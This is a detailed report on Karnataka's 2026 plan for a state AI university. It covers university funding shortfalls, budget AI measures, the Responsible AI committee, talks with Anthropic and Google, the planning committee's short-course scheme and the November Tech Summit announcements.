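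Pensions also strain the universities' finances. The University of Mysore budgeted for income of Rs 295.59 crore and spending of Rs 403.31 crore in 2025-26, its third consecutive deficit, according to The Hindu's *Mysore varsity presents deficit budget of ₹107.72 crore*. Star of Mysore's *Pension tension for 1,900 UoM retirees* quoted the vice-chancellor as saying that 1,900 pensioners cost about Rs 150 crore a year and that the government had allotted Rs 50 crore. Kuvempu University asked for about Rs 29 crore for pensions and received Rs 15 crore. It had been unable to pay pensions to staff who had retired in the previous five years, according to Deccan Herald.

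In February 2026 Siddaramaiah told the state's vice-chancellors that all universities were in financial difficulty, according to The Federal's *Karnataka vice-chancellors meeting*. The state government also faces constraints. PRS cites the national auditor's finding that Karnataka's "guarantee" schemes, the welfare benefits Congress promised before the 2023 election, cut infrastructure spending by Rs 5,229 crore in 2023-24.

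Yet a new university costs little compared with the state budget. Rs 342 crore over five years is about Rs 68 crore a year, or 0.02% of the Rs 3.38 lakh crore (3.38 trillion rupees) that Karnataka plans to spend on salaries, pensions, interest, subsidies and other current costs in 2026-27. The state could have afforded to fund one or two of the district universities properly, but it chose to found eight and then gave priority to other things.

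### The tribal university at Challakere

The government is still planning more universities. At the end of October 2026, the Kannada-language newspaper Kannada Prabha (2026) reported that the cabinet had approved the state's first tribal university, on 120 acres at Challakere in Chitradurga district, roughly 200 km from Bengaluru. The same decision included Rs 33.36 crore for a new development corporation for Adivasis (indigenous communities), but no budget for the university itself is known. Kannada Prabha also reported that Shivakumar had said a few days earlier that the cabinet would discuss a Buddhist university as well. Siddaramaiah had earlier promised a university for Vachana literature, the devotional verse of medieval Kannada poets.

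| Institution | Land | Money |
|---|---|---|
| District universities, 2022 | None provided | Rs 2 crore a year each |
| Higher Education Council's estimate for one university | 100-200 acres | Rs 342 crore over five years |
| Tribal university, Challakere | 120 acres approved | No sum known |
| AI university | 100 acres planned | To come from the state, companies and donors |

Both new projects would meet the council's land standard, a clear improvement on 2022. The tribal university has slightly more than the 100 acres that the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported in August for the AI university. However, an acre in or near Bengaluru costs far more than one in Challakere, so the land promised to the AI university is worth more and may be harder to provide. The AI university also has more potential sources of money. Hindustan Times lists government support, industry partnerships,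 corporate social responsibility (CSR) contributions, philanthropy and research sponsorship. A tribal university in a dry rural district can expect little from most of these and will depend almost wholly on the state.

University Visvesvaraya College of Engineering, an old college in Bengaluru, may be a better precedent for the AI university. On 3 September 2026 the cabinet approved Rs 249 crore to develop it along the lines of an Indian Institute of Technology. The money will come from about Rs 600 crore that Visvesvaraya Technological University recovered after a legal dispute, according to ThePrint's *K’taka Cabinet sanctions Rs 25 cr for fodder aid* (2026). The state is therefore willing to commit a large sum to technical education in its capital. But Ashwath Narayan had promised the same upgrade in December 2021, nearly five years earlier, and the state funded it only after the disputed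 money was recovered.

### Whether a university in Bengaluru would fare better

The AI university would avoid several of the problems that weakened the district universities. Lecturers who refused to move to Koppal or Chamarajanagar might gladly work in Bengaluru. Students would not compare its degree with an older one from a parent university. It would start with no pensions to pay and with a chief minister whose reputation is tied to it. Shivakumar also knows why the earlier universities failed better than most politicians do, because he has listed the reasons himself.

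Being in Bengaluru has done little for the city's existing public universities. In August 2026, Bengaluru City University had nine permanent teachers for 161 sanctioned posts, and 217 guest lecturers. Bangalore University had 113 permanent teachers for 365 posts. Bengaluru North University had four for 66 in December 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Karnataka’s State Universities On The Brink Of Closure*. Maharani Cluster and Nrupathunga had none. The universities found hundreds of guest lecturers, so qualified people were available, but the state had not agreed to pay for permanent posts. Former university administrators have blamed the vacancies on governments' reluctance to take on lasting salary and pension costs, which would apply to an AI university too.

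Companies could ease the problem by paying for professorships, but they and other donors often prefer to give laboratories, equipment or scholarships, which they can finish paying for, whereas a professor hired at 35 may need a salary for 30 years. The Deccan Herald editorial argued that raising CSR funds is "easier said than done" for state universities, because most vice-chancellors are academics with little experience of dealing with large corporations. An AI university in Bengaluru would have more obvious donors than most, and could appoint a vice-chancellor who knows them.

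Companies might also lend engineers as part-time teachers. That would suit practical courses, but it could leave the university, like Bengaluru City University, with a few permanent staff and many visitors. When Siddaramaiah compared guest lecturers to the visiting professors of leading foreign universities, Rezavi objected that visitors at those universities add to a large permanent faculty rather than replace it.

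The AI university would also lack the income that saved Bidar, unless its Act lets it affiliate colleges. And it could suffer from a change of government, as the BJP's universities did. The next state election is due by May 2028, which leaves little time to get from a bill to a campus with permanent staff.

Karnataka opened eight universities in one month, and with guest lecturers and borrowed rooms it could probably open the AI university quickly too. Its record gives much more reason to doubt that permanent teachers will follow. In 2022, the bill's financial memorandum showed the shortage of money six months before the universities opened. For the AI university, the equivalent early signs will be how much the state itself commits each year and how many permanent posts it agrees to fund.

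## March to July 2026: from AI programme to university announcement

On 6 March 2026 Siddaramaiah, then Karnataka's chief minister, presented a state budget with AI measures for farming, schools, colleges and public services. The budget relied on existing institutions for AI teaching and research and did not include an AI university. Shivakumar announced one a little over four months later.

### AI in the March budget

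Siddaramaiah's budget speech contained about a dozen AI measures, but Lokmat Times' *Integrating AI across farming, education, public services at core of Karnataka Budget* (2026) gives a sum for only four of them.

| Measure | Where or with whom | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Kaveri 3.0, AI-based software for registering property | Government departments | Rs 65 crore |
| Two AI centres of excellence | Bengaluru, with two life-science institutes and the trade body NASSCOM | Rs 16 crore |
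| AI data labs | 50 government colleges in smaller cities | Rs 10 crore |
| AI centre of excellence | Indian Institute of Information Technology (IIIT), Raichur | Rs 5 crore |

The four sums total Rs 96 crore (960 million rupees), about 0.02% of the Rs 4.13 lakh crore that PRS says the state planned to spend in the year, excluding debt repayment. Two-thirds of the Rs 96 crore is for the property software, which leaves Rs 31 crore for teaching and research.

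Funding for the data labs works out to Rs 20 lakh (2 million rupees) per college, enough to equip a room with ordinary computers. A single server with eight high-end AI chips, however, costs more than ten times as much. The colleges could still teach a good deal by renting computing power online, and the Union government's AI mission, a partner in the labs, may add funding.

Several measures with no published budget would reach far more people. The state planned to work with IIT Dharwad on a digital tutor that would adapt to each of about 12.28 lakh (1.2 million) students in Classes 8 to 12. It also planned to add AI to its call centre for farmers and its helpline for complaints about food rations, and to start AI courses in government polytechnics and engineering colleges. It would send 250 engineering graduates from the Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged communities,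 to IITs and other national institutes for advanced training.

An existing institution would also host the largest AI research project in the state budget. ThePrint's *Siddaramaiah gives push for AI in Karnataka Budget* (2026) reports that a technology park under IISc would set up a robotics and AI campus in Bengaluru within the year, with the state's electronics corporation and the Indian space agency.

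In March, therefore, the government was doing what critics of a separate AI university would recommend, but with very little money. It promised far more for conventional technical education. Siddaramaiah pledged Rs 500 crore, five times the total for the four costed AI measures, to develop University Visvesvaraya College of Engineering on the model of an IIT, according to The South First's *Karnataka budget 2026-27*. In September the cabinet approved about half of that amount, so even a figure in a budget speech is a poor guide to what the state will release.

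By April 2026, ministers were also announcing a much bigger target of training 5 lakh (500,000) graduates a year in AI, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka aims to lead in responsible AI, to train 5 lakh graduates*. This is probably close to the number of people who earn a degree in Karnataka each year. Training on that scale can only mean short courses, which a state can run without founding a university.

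### The Responsible AI committee

The state's new Committee on Responsible AI first met on 12 March, six days after the budget. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of Infosys, chaired it, and N Manjula, the senior civil servant in the state's IT department, was co-chair. The committee was to write a policy for the safe and ethical use of AI in government systems and public services, with a scheme for classifying uses by risk and a plan for carrying it out, according to Rediff's *Karnataka Establishes Committee to Guide Ethical AI Use in Government* (2026).

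The members discussed which practices the state should prohibit or restrict. They considered four:

- giving citizens social scores
- unlawful or disproportionate surveillance
- profiling that discriminates against people or excludes them
- automated decisions with high stakes and no meaningful human oversight

They also discussed extra approvals and reviews for high-risk uses in fields such as welfare, health care, education, policing and recruitment. NDTV's *Karnataka Forms AI Committee For Ethical Use Of AI In Governance* adds that the committee would recommend privacy safeguards and independent audits.

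In the budget, Siddaramaiah promised to record attendance by facial recognition in schools, colleges, hostels and anganwadis, the government centres that look after children under six, and to publish the data every day. He argued that this would make attendance records accurate and open, which is a reasonable aim where food and money depend on the number of children present. But it would also mean collecting the faces of very young children, in one of the fields that the committee regarded as high-risk. The plan was therefore an obvious test case for a policy, which would be of little use without a way to judge whether such surveillance was disproportionate.

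The committee's membership may have made such questions harder. Deccan Herald lists 13 members, six of whom worked for companies: two for IBM and one each for Accenture, Kyndryl, Wipro and the Indian AI start-up Sarvam. The only university academic was the director of IIIT Bangalore. The list includes no organisation that represents welfare claimants, patients or parents. People from large IT firms know how such systems fail in practice, which is a good reason to include some. However, the committee was also to work on rules for how the government buys AI and vets its suppliers, and several of these firms sell IT services to governments.

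The committee was to deliver an interim report within 60 days and final recommendations within 90. Counting from the first meeting, those deadlines fell on 11 May and 10 June. Neither report seems to have come out by early December. The change of chief minister between the two deadlines may explain part of the delay, but Priyank Kharge, the IT minister who had welcomed the committee in March, kept that post under Shivakumar.

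In July, Shivakumar presented the AI university as part of a plan to make Karnataka a leading centre for "responsible" AI. The committee was supposed to define what the state means by "responsible". Without its policy, the university's planners have no official definition to work from.

### The AI centre at Raichur

The AI centre at IIIT Raichur is the most detailed budget measure. On 19 July, five days after the university was announced, Kharge said the cabinet had approved Rs 12 crore for the centre over five years. The original Rs 5 crore comes from the budget and the other Rs 7 crore from LEAP, the state's Rs 1,000 crore programme for start-ups outside Bengaluru, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka Cabinet clears Rs 12 crore AI Centre at IIIT Raichur*.

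The centre is to serve the 13 districts of North Karnataka. It would have AI laboratories, computing equipment and facilities for building prototypes, and would run training programmes and support start-ups. Its researchers would work on problems in farming, health care, education, small business and government. A separate company would run the project in three phases, starting with construction and ending with the centre covering its own costs.

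The Raichur centre's Rs 12 crore over five years comes to Rs 2.4 crore a year. Each of the 2022 district universities was meant to run on Rs 2 crore a year, and they could not manage. The Raichur centre has an easier task because it can use the staff and buildings of an existing institute, but Rs 2.4 crore a year is still little money for laboratories, computers, training and outreach across 13 districts. A centre in a poor region will also have trouble earning its own income after five years.

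Still, the Raichur project had a budget, a source of funds, a legal form and a cabinet decision within five months of the March speech. The university had none of these when Shivakumar announced it.

### The meeting with company leaders on 8 July

On 1 June, two days before he took office, Shivakumar promised to bring AI into education, according to Asianet Newsable's *BJP slams Cong govt for no development; DKS promises AI in education* (2026). He seems to have first mentioned a university in public on 8 July, after a meeting in Bengaluru with more than 200 leaders of global capability centres (GCCs).

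"There is a proposal to set up an AI university," he told reporters, adding that the government had asked everyone for suggestions. He called it "a new idea", although three other state governments had already announced one. Careers360's *Karnataka considering setting up AI university, seeks industry suggestions* (2026) also reports that, by his account, the company leaders wanted a plan for getting around Bengaluru and had talked about centres of excellence, research, and the state's programme for moving business beyond the capital. They told him that Karnataka needed to do more on policy than other states.

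That list does not include a university, though the subject may well have come up, since talent and training were on the meeting's agenda. Employers who want more skilled staff might welcome a new source of them, but by Shivakumar's account the idea came from the government, which then asked companies what they thought. This is weaker evidence of demand than a request from the companies would have been.

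Shivakumar told the companies that firms creating jobs in smaller cities would get land at lower rents and permission to build twice the usual floor area on a plot. He named Mangaluru, Kalaburagi, Belagavi and Dharwad as cities where the government would provide infrastructure. A week later, all four were announced as campus sites for the AI university.

He also said that Bengaluru has more than 35% of India's GCCs, which helps to check his claim, in a speech six days later, that the city has "thousands" of them. If Bengaluru had even 2,000 and they were 35% of the total, India would have about 5,700. Siddaramaiah's budget speech in March put the number in the whole state at more than 550. With 2,000 in Bengaluru alone, the state government would have missed nearly three-quarters of the state's centres. The budget's figure is much more believable. Several hundred engineering centres are still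 a large pool of possible employers and partners, but the university's planners should not count on thousands.

### The announcement of 14 July

On 14 July, within six days of the proposal, Shivakumar announced that Karnataka would establish India's first "government-driven" AI university. He was opening Google I/O Connect India, a Google conference for software developers, in Bengaluru. According to a report by the news agency PTI, carried by ThePrint, he said the university's purposes were to train world-class AI talent, advance research, and bring universities, industry and government closer together.

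Six days is too short for a serious consultation on whether to found a university, so the suggestions he had asked for on 8 July could only have affected what kind of university it would be. That question stayed open. Rao (2026), in *Google launches new AI initiatives as Karnataka pushes for green data centres*, reported that Shivakumar said at the conference that the state would develop the university in consultation with industry. There is no sign that the cabinet had discussed it by then. The announcement was a promise by the chief minister to an audience of technology companies and developers, almost five months before the cabinet reportedly approved a bill.

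Press reports used different terms for the university. Hindustan Times used both "driven" and "sponsored". Udayavani used the Kannada for "government-sponsored", while Upadhyaya (2026), in Kannada Prabha, wrote "government-led". Rao wrote "public". Some of the variation probably comes from translation between English and Kannada, but the terms imply different commitments. A government that sponsors a university pays for it, whereas one that drives or leads it might leave others to pay much of the cost, and "public" is the only term that indicates who would own it.

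### The AI Hub and the invitation to Google

In the same speech, Shivakumar announced an AI Hub, an incubation centre where start-ups, companies and others could do AI research and development. Incubators usually give young companies workspace, advice and sometimes equipment or money. Angel One's *Karnataka Set to Open India's 1st Government-Led AI University* (2026), a stockbroker's summary of news reports, describes the Hub more loosely as a common platform for start-ups, companies, researchers and educational institutions.

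An incubator could give the university's students start-ups to work in and its researchers a place to turn their results into products. But Shivakumar did not say whether the university would run the Hub or share a site with it. He also did not explain how the Hub would differ from the robotics and AI campus and the two centres of excellence that the state had promised Bengaluru in March. All four would look for partners among the same companies, and probably for some of the same specialists.

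Shivakumar then invited Google to work with the state in five areas:

1. AI tools for education, health care, agriculture and small businesses
2. support for start-ups that tackle Indian problems on a large scale
3. more chances for students across Karnataka to learn about AI
4. making the state a global laboratory for responsible technology
5. a deeper commitment from Google as a long-term partner

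None of the five mentions the university, but the third is the closest to it. The fourth depends on the safeguards that the Responsible AI committee was meant to write, because the people of Karnataka would be trying out the technology in a "global laboratory". The fifth is a request for goodwill rather than an area of work.

Google also made announcements that day for developers, start-ups, businesses and educational institutions across India. Rao reported that Shivakumar hinted at a role for Google in the state's planned data centres. Google is not known to have promised money, staff or computing power for the university. It has had engineers in Bengaluru for more than two decades, so it has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the state. But it could do so through free courses and cloud credits, which cost it much less than supporting a university.

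### The plan for six campuses

Angel One gives the fullest account of the campuses. The main one would cover 100 acres in Bengaluru, with regional campuses in Kalaburagi, Belagavi, Hubballi-Dharwad, Mangaluru and Mysuru. The state would also teach AI in schools from Class VI, when children are about 11, build two green data centres and adopt a state AI policy. PTI's long account of the speech does not give the size or location of any campus. Other reports attributed those details to the government, so they probably came from a separate statement by the chief minister's office.

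Angel One is a broker's blog and would be weak evidence alone, but other reports support parts of its account. Upadhyaya reported the lessons from Class VI, which Shivakumar turned into a named school programme on 15 August, according to The Pioneer's *CM Shivkumar announces AI education programme for schools in Karnataka*. Rao reported that the government was considering one data centre near Bengaluru and another in a coastal district. The 100-acre figure appeared in the press again in August. The list of regional campuses has less support from July, though it fits well with what Shivakumar had told the GCC leaders.

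The five places also make sense as industrial policy. Four are the cities where he had just offered companies infrastructure, and the March budget named the fifth, Mysuru, as the state's second IT city. A company might move to Kalaburagi if it could hire trained people there, and students might stay if there were companies to work for. But each side has reason to wait for the other. If the campuses open first, their early graduates will mostly leave for Bengaluru.

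Regional campuses would also address the fair complaint that Bengaluru already has more AI teaching than anywhere else in the state. Poorer students from the north could study without paying Bengaluru rents. But six campuses would need six sets of teachers and laboratories, and even one set would be hard to find in this field. All five regional locations already have a public university nearby, and most of Karnataka's public universities have too few permanent staff. The state could reach the same students more cheaply by putting a few AI lecturers in those universities and sharing the main campus's courses with them.

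The green data centres, which would use energy efficiently or run on clean power, might not help the university either. Companies would rent most of the capacity, so students and researchers would benefit only if the state reserved some of it for them or paid for their use, and neither was mentioned in July.

The state AI policy is separate from the Responsible AI committee's work. Angel One describes the policy as a framework for investment, research and business in AI, which suggests that it is meant to attract companies. The committee was to set limits on the government's own systems. Karnataka could finish the policy without completing the committee's work, and after July it had more political reason to do so.

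### What Shivakumar left out

In July, Shivakumar did not say what the university would cost, when it would open, how many students it would take, which degrees it would offer or who would govern it. The planning committee and the bill later dealt with some of these points.

The most serious gap was the missing cost. The budget for the year to March 2027 had no provision for an AI university, so to spend a significant amount before then, the government would have to ask the legislature for extra money or move it from something else. The state was also planning a revenue deficit of Rs 22,957 crore, which meant borrowing for its running costs. This would not prevent it from buying land or putting up a building, since governments often borrow for those, but salaries would add to the deficit every year.

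Outsiders could not estimate the cost either, because it depends on the other missing details. IIIT Bangalore teaches on about nine acres and IISc has more than 400, so 100 acres could hold anything from a small research institute with room to grow to a university with many thousands of students. "World-class talent" could mean a few dozen doctorates a year, while the "AI-ready workforce" that Rao reported suggests large undergraduate classes or short courses. These options would need different teachers and very different amounts of money per student.

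The announcement gave no opening date, which was probably wise given how many dates Karnataka's neighbours have missed. It also didn't explain how the university would be governed, which is harder to defend. Shivakumar had invited industry to help design the university, and companies would want to know whether that meant seats on its governing body, a say over the syllabus or only a chance to donate. Students and teachers would want to know too, because they might be wary of giving companies that much influence.

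The details accompanying the chief minister's speech covered campuses in six places but did not give the cost of any of them. This omission is more telling than the lack of a financial plan in the speech itself, which opened a developers' conference and could not be expected to include one.

### First reactions

The clearest reaction from industry came on 24 July, when Shivakumar met business leaders in Bengaluru. Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, founder of the biotechnology company Biocon, called the city India's AI capital and praised the government's efforts, according to *Karnataka Plans AI University, Rural Education Push*. She was supporting the state's general direction, not judging the university, and is not reported to have offered it anything.

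At the same meeting, Shivakumar said that industry would participate in the university. He also asked the business leaders to invest in rural schools, where he wanted to introduce AI education, and to take part in the state's annual technology fair. A company funds such things from a single budget, and rural schools compete strongly for it because a donor can equip a classroom for a small sum and see the result within a year.

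On 1 June, before the announcement, the BJP's state president, BY Vijayendra, said that "no development work has been done" in the government's three years in office, and predicted that this would not change under Shivakumar. In July, the party does not seem to have responded to the university plan, and academics do not seem to have responded in detail.

The lack of opposition is little evidence of the plan's merits. The plan had no cost estimate, bill or site, so critics had few specifics to attack. The BJP was also in an awkward position because it had founded eight universities and objected when Congress proposed to close them. It could still easily ask what would make this university different. Shivakumar had told the Assembly sixteen months earlier that the state's new universities were "not viable", and he had not yet explained how this one would differ.

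## July to November 2026: the planning committee and the short courses

After the July announcement, the state government appointed a committee to plan the AI university and decided to start with short courses before the university existed. These courses need neither an Act nor a campus, and companies would provide much of the teaching.

On 24 July Shivakumar also asked business leaders to invest "in the rural schools, not in the towns", and said the government would plan a curriculum too, according to *Karnataka Plans AI University, Rural Education Push*. On 15 August he announced a school programme called AI Akshara Abhiyana and Coding Gurukula (roughly, "AI literacy campaign and coding school"), The Pioneer reported. By then the government was asking companies to help with schools, short courses and a university.

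### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, held at least two rounds of talks with the state that summer. It had opened an office in Bengaluru on 16 February, and India is the second-largest market for its Claude.ai service, according to Anthropic (2026).

Priyank Kharge, the state's home and IT minister, visited that office in late July. Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka Partners Anthropic To Explore AI in Governance, Education* (2026) reports one agreement from the visit, to set up two working groups with the state's Centre for e-Governance and its Home Department to look for government tasks AI could help with. The two sides also discussed Claude certifications for students, professionals and businesses, and Anthropic's programmes for science and education.

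On 6 August Shivakumar met an Anthropic delegation led by Michael Sellitto, its head of international policy. Business Today (2026) lists four other Anthropic executives at the meeting, including Irina Ghose, who runs the company in India. The AI university was one of many subjects, and Shivakumar also asked for advice on reducing fraud in government systems and keeping examination papers secret. ANI's *Karnataka-Anthropic AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed offering Claude certification through Nipuna Karnataka, the state's technology training scheme, and "agreed to continue engagement on AI-led innovation".

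Karnataka and Anthropic have agreed to keep talking. The headline on ANI's story said that Karnataka "partners with" Anthropic, but The Week (2026) wrote of a "potential" long-term partnership. Deccan Chronicle, reporting a release from the chief minister's office, likewise said the two sides had discussed the certification programmes. Anthropic is not known to have promised the university any money, teachers, computing power or courses.

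Certification would give the state a ready-made course and the company students who had learned on its product. Employers that use Claude might well value the certificate, but it would mainly show that the holder can work with one company's tools, which change several times a year. The same is true of any technology company's certificate, so a state has good reason to mix such courses with more general teaching.

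### Two lakh people and 100 acres

The state aimed to train about two lakh (200,000) people in AI before the university opened, and Shivakumar had asked Anthropic's delegation for help with this, according to Upadhyaya's report in Kannada Prabha on 7 August. ANI's account of the same meeting mentions only "large-scale skilling programmes", so the number rests on thinner evidence than the meeting itself. ("Skilling" is the Indian policy word for short job training.)

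The deadline is odd because the university has no opening date, and a later opening would make the target easier to meet. If the university opened two years after the target appeared, the state would have to train more than 8,000 people a month, starting immediately.

It was also one of several targets that overlap.

| Date | Source of the target | People to be trained | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
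| November 2024 | Nipuna Karnataka | 1 lakh, in AI and other advanced technologies | One year |
| By April 2026 | Skill Development Department | At least 5 lakh graduates | Every year |
| August 2026 | Shivakumar's talks with Anthropic | About 2 lakh | Before the AI university opens |
| November 2026 | Bengaluru Tech Summit | 63,200 students and professionals | Not known |

The Skill Development Department's figure, which The News Minute reported, is much higher than the August one. At that rate, the state would train two lakh people in under five months. Nobody has explained publicly how the targets relate to each other. An engineering student who takes one company's AI course could count towards all four, so adding them up would greatly overstate the number of people trained.

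The plans for the university itself also became a little firmer in August. Early in the month, Kharge said the university would come soon. On 8 August, Madhyamam reported that a draft bill would come before the legislature's winter session and that the government would take over 100 acres. The bill has kept to that timetable so far, since the cabinet approved it in time for a winter session.

No site was publicly known by the end of November, and it is unclear whether the state already owns the 100 acres. If it does, the cabinet can set them aside. If it has to acquire them from private owners, a national law of 2013 normally requires a study of the social effects, a chance to object, and compensation well above the market price. In July 2025 Karnataka dropped a plan to acquire 1,777 acres of farmland at Devanahalli, near Bengaluru's airport, after farmers had protested for more than three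 years. Acquiring 100 acres would affect far fewer people, but the price could still be a problem. At an assumed Rs 3 crore (30 million rupees) an acre, the land alone would cost Rs 300 crore, not far below the Rs 342 crore that the Higher Education Council thought a whole new university needed.

### The consultation committee

The KAIU Consultation Committee first met in Bengaluru on 5 September. Its job is to prepare a "comprehensive roadmap" for setting up the university in phases. The chairman is Kris Gopalakrishnan, who also chairs the start-up investor Axilor Ventures. The co-chair is N Manjula of the state's IT department. These details come from the chief minister's office, as reported in webindia123's *Karnataka AI University Consultation Committee holds first meeting* (2026).

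Gopalakrishnan is well placed to bring in companies and donors, and has been a major donor to brain research at IISc. But he and Manjula hold the same positions on the Responsible AI committee, whose reports were already overdue, so the state was relying on two busy people for both pieces of work.

No list of the committee's other members is known, though the meeting brought together senior people from technology companies, academia and the state government. The balance between these groups matters because the committee will advise on what companies contribute and who checks their courses, and a committee made up mostly of potential suppliers would find it awkward to recommend strict checks.

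At the meeting, the members discussed the university and the courses to run before it opens. The university would combine degree teaching, continuing education for adults, advanced research and work on practical problems. It could offer joint programmes with leading institutions in Karnataka and elsewhere, work with foreign universities and provide routes to a PhD. Until the university can legally award degrees itself, a partner institution would have to award any PhD.

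The committee looked to companies and other institutions for adjunct and visiting faculty. This is a sensible way to begin because AI specialists are scarce and expensive, but the same approach left Bengaluru's existing public universities with hundreds of temporary lecturers and very few permanent ones. The account of the meeting does not give a number of permanent posts.

Gopalakrishnan described the meeting as "moving from vision to action". The short courses were to be the immediate action, while the bill and the other steps towards a university went ahead in parallel.

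### How the short courses would work

The committee wants to start by listing the AI courses and certificates that companies already offer, and the classrooms, laboratories and training centres that colleges already have. It would then pick out courses that could start soon and match them with places to teach them. Companies could supply course material, teachers, mentors and practical projects.

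Using companies' existing courses is quicker and cheaper than building a campus, and it avoids the expense of remaking them. But the choice of courses will depend on what companies offer. They have plenty of training for people who might use their software, and less reason to produce a course in Kannada for a health worker or a small farmer.

A committee cannot easily employ staff or sign contracts, so the state also planned to create "an appropriate entity" to coordinate companies and colleges. In September, it had still not decided the entity's legal form. The closest model may be the separate company planned for a similar purpose at the AI centre in Raichur.

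The committee discussed five kinds of course. In India the terms usually mean the following:

- certificate courses, which last weeks or months and cover one skill or tool
- diplomas, which are longer and cover a wider field
- finishing-school programmes, which prepare recent graduates for a first job
- executive education, which is part-time teaching for managers
- reskilling, which prepares people for different work when their present jobs are changing

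The list of subjects is just as broad. It includes generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code; agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision; and "physical AI", which covers robots and other machines that act in the world. The other subjects are data analytics, cloud technologies, cybersecurity, AI infrastructure and data centres, semiconductors and hardware, and basic AI literacy.

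Several of these were established IT subjects long before the current interest in AI. A course in cloud computing may be very useful to an engineer, but if it counts as AI training, the state can reach its targets partly by renaming what companies already teach. The subjects also differ greatly in cost, because thousands of people can take an AI literacy course online, while a course on chips or robots needs equipment and someone to supervise its use. If the state is under pressure to train large numbers of people, it will tend to favour AI literacy courses.

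The intended students include university students, graduates, technology professionals, professionals in other fields, rural youth, and people who want to go into AI research or start a business. One syllabus would hardly suit them all, since an engineer with ten years' experience may need two weeks on a new tool, while a school leaver in a village may first need regular access to a computer and some English.

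The committee proposed using existing college buildings and AI laboratories to reach people outside Bengaluru. The first phase of the 50 college laboratories promised in the March budget covers 23 institutions, according to Elets CIO's *Karnataka to Set Up 50 AI Labs in Government Colleges* (2026).

If each laboratory has 30 seats and takes two outside classes a day, each for two hours, a 60-hour course would last six weeks. A laboratory could then train roughly 480 people a year in eight rounds. The first 23 laboratories would train about 11,000 people a year. All 50 would train about 24,000, and would need more than eight years to train two lakh people. The state would therefore have to teach most of them online, in company training rooms or in much shorter courses.

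### Who would check the certificates

The committee also planned an academic framework for evaluating and validating the syllabuses, assessments and certificates. This could be the most valuable part of the scheme, because employers already see many AI certificates and have little time to find out what each one involves. They could learn more from a certificate if a trusted body had checked that the course was up to date and its examination hard enough.

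No such body is known to exist yet. Its independence would matter, because a company that teaches, examines and certifies its own trainees has little reason to fail any of them. The state would also have little reason to fail trainees if it had promised a large number of successful ones. A separate examination, set by people who neither teach the course nor sell the software, would remove much of this conflict of interest, but it would cost money and lower the pass rate.

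The members also discussed judging the courses by jobs, new businesses and other economic opportunities, in addition to the number of people trained. These are better measures than attendance, but the state would need to track who had a job before the course, who had one six months afterwards, and at what pay. Even then, some graduates would have found work without the course. For software engineers who already have jobs, the state would have to ask about pay or a change of role instead. Counting new businesses has a similar weakness, since registering a company is much easier than keeping it going for two years.

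### How a certificate differs from a degree

The short courses can start before the AI university has the legal power to award degrees, because a company or training centre can issue a certificate in its own name, but completing a course does not make someone a graduate of the university.

A 60-hour certificate course involves far less study than a degree. Under India's national credit framework, about 30 hours of learning make one credit, and a three-year degree needs at least 120 credits, or about 3,600 hours. The course would therefore be worth two credits, less than 2% of a degree. Those credits would count towards a degree only if a recognised institution awarded them and the student's university accepted them. As far as is known, no one has decided whether the AI university would accept credits from the short courses. That decision would affect students who hope to start with a certificate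 and go on to one of its degrees.

Master's courses and many government posts also require a degree, and many private employers use degrees to sort applications. A certificate does not replace a degree for these purposes, so it is most useful to someone who already has a degree and wants to show a recent skill. It could be much less useful to rural youth without degrees, one of the groups the state most wants to reach.

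Short courses have an advantage over degrees in AI because the field changes so quickly. Much of what students learned about particular tools in the first year of a three-year degree would be out of date by the time they graduated. A degree has to justify its length by teaching mathematics, programming and scientific method, which stay useful for longer. The committee's plan to offer both short courses and degrees is reasonable, provided the state does not present the certificates as a substitute for the university.

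### Nipuna Karnataka

The state already had a scheme much like the one the committee described. Nipuna Karnataka ("nipuna" means skilled) began at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2024, when the state signed memorandums of understanding with five partners to train one lakh people in advanced technologies within a year. The scheme aimed to place 70% of them in relevant jobs, according to BusinessWorld.

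Intel was to train 20,000 people a year in AI, Microsoft 10,000 in deep tech (technology based on new science or engineering), and Accenture 10,000 in fields such as cybersecurity and quantum computing. IBM, which had the largest share, and the fifth partner were to train the remaining 60,000.

Nipuna relied on companies for large-scale training, with a commitment to measure the results in jobs, two years before the AI university's committee discussed doing the same. Its placement target of 70,000 people in relevant work for every one lakh trained was more precise than anything known to have come from the September meeting.

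The committee's plan would go further than Nipuna by adding an academic check on the courses, using college laboratories across the state, and taking in people from outside the technology industry. All three are worthwhile, but the state could have added them to Nipuna without planning a university.

The relationship between the two schemes is still unclear. Nipuna's courses will presumably be among the first the committee lists when it maps existing company courses. The August talks placed Claude certification under Nipuna, although the same meeting also discussed the AI university. The simplest arrangement would be for Nipuna to keep running the courses and for the new academic body to check them. If the state sets up a second scheme instead, companies will have to deal with two sets of officials, and the public will have to compare separate figures for each scheme.

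### The Bengaluru Tech Summit

The state made its next announcements on the plan at its annual technology summit, held from 17 to 19 November 2026. On the first day, the government announced six technology projects and a plan to train 63,200 engineering students, diploma students and professionals in emerging AI technologies, according to Coastal Digest's *Karnataka unveils six technology initiatives, plans AI training for 63,200 students* (2026). BioSpectrum's *Karnataka announces AI skilling programme for 63,200 students and professionals* has the same figure.

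The figure of 63,200 places is so exact that it probably comes from adding up places on particular courses, which would make it more credible than a round two lakh. It is less than a third of the August target. The places are described as being mostly for people whom companies find easiest to train. Many diploma students come from small towns and villages, but the description does not mention rural youth outside college or professionals in other fields. It is not known whether the places belong to Nipuna, to the committee's short courses or to both.

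The AI Hub is the project most closely connected with the university. The state will set it up at IIIT Bangalore as "an initial step" towards the university. According to ThePrint, Shivakumar described the Hub in July only as an incubation centre. By November its work also included AI education and training, which made it more like a small forerunner of the university.

IIIT Bangalore is a good choice to host the Hub. It is a deemed university with its own teachers and laboratories, so it could award degrees or credits for the Hub's courses, which the AI university cannot yet do. If the Hub does well, the government will have to explain more carefully what a new 100-acre campus would add.

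Another of the six projects, the Bengaluru Robotics and AI Innovation Zone (BRAINZ), appears to be the robotics and AI campus that Siddaramaiah promised in March. That would make the campus separate from the Hub, which was still unclear in July. The state is developing BRAINZ with a technology park at IISc. In March it expected the campus to be ready within the year, but in November the nine-acre facility was still a proposal. The state hopes BRAINZ will attract Rs 1,000 crore over five years, a figure that refers to outside investment and not to state spending.

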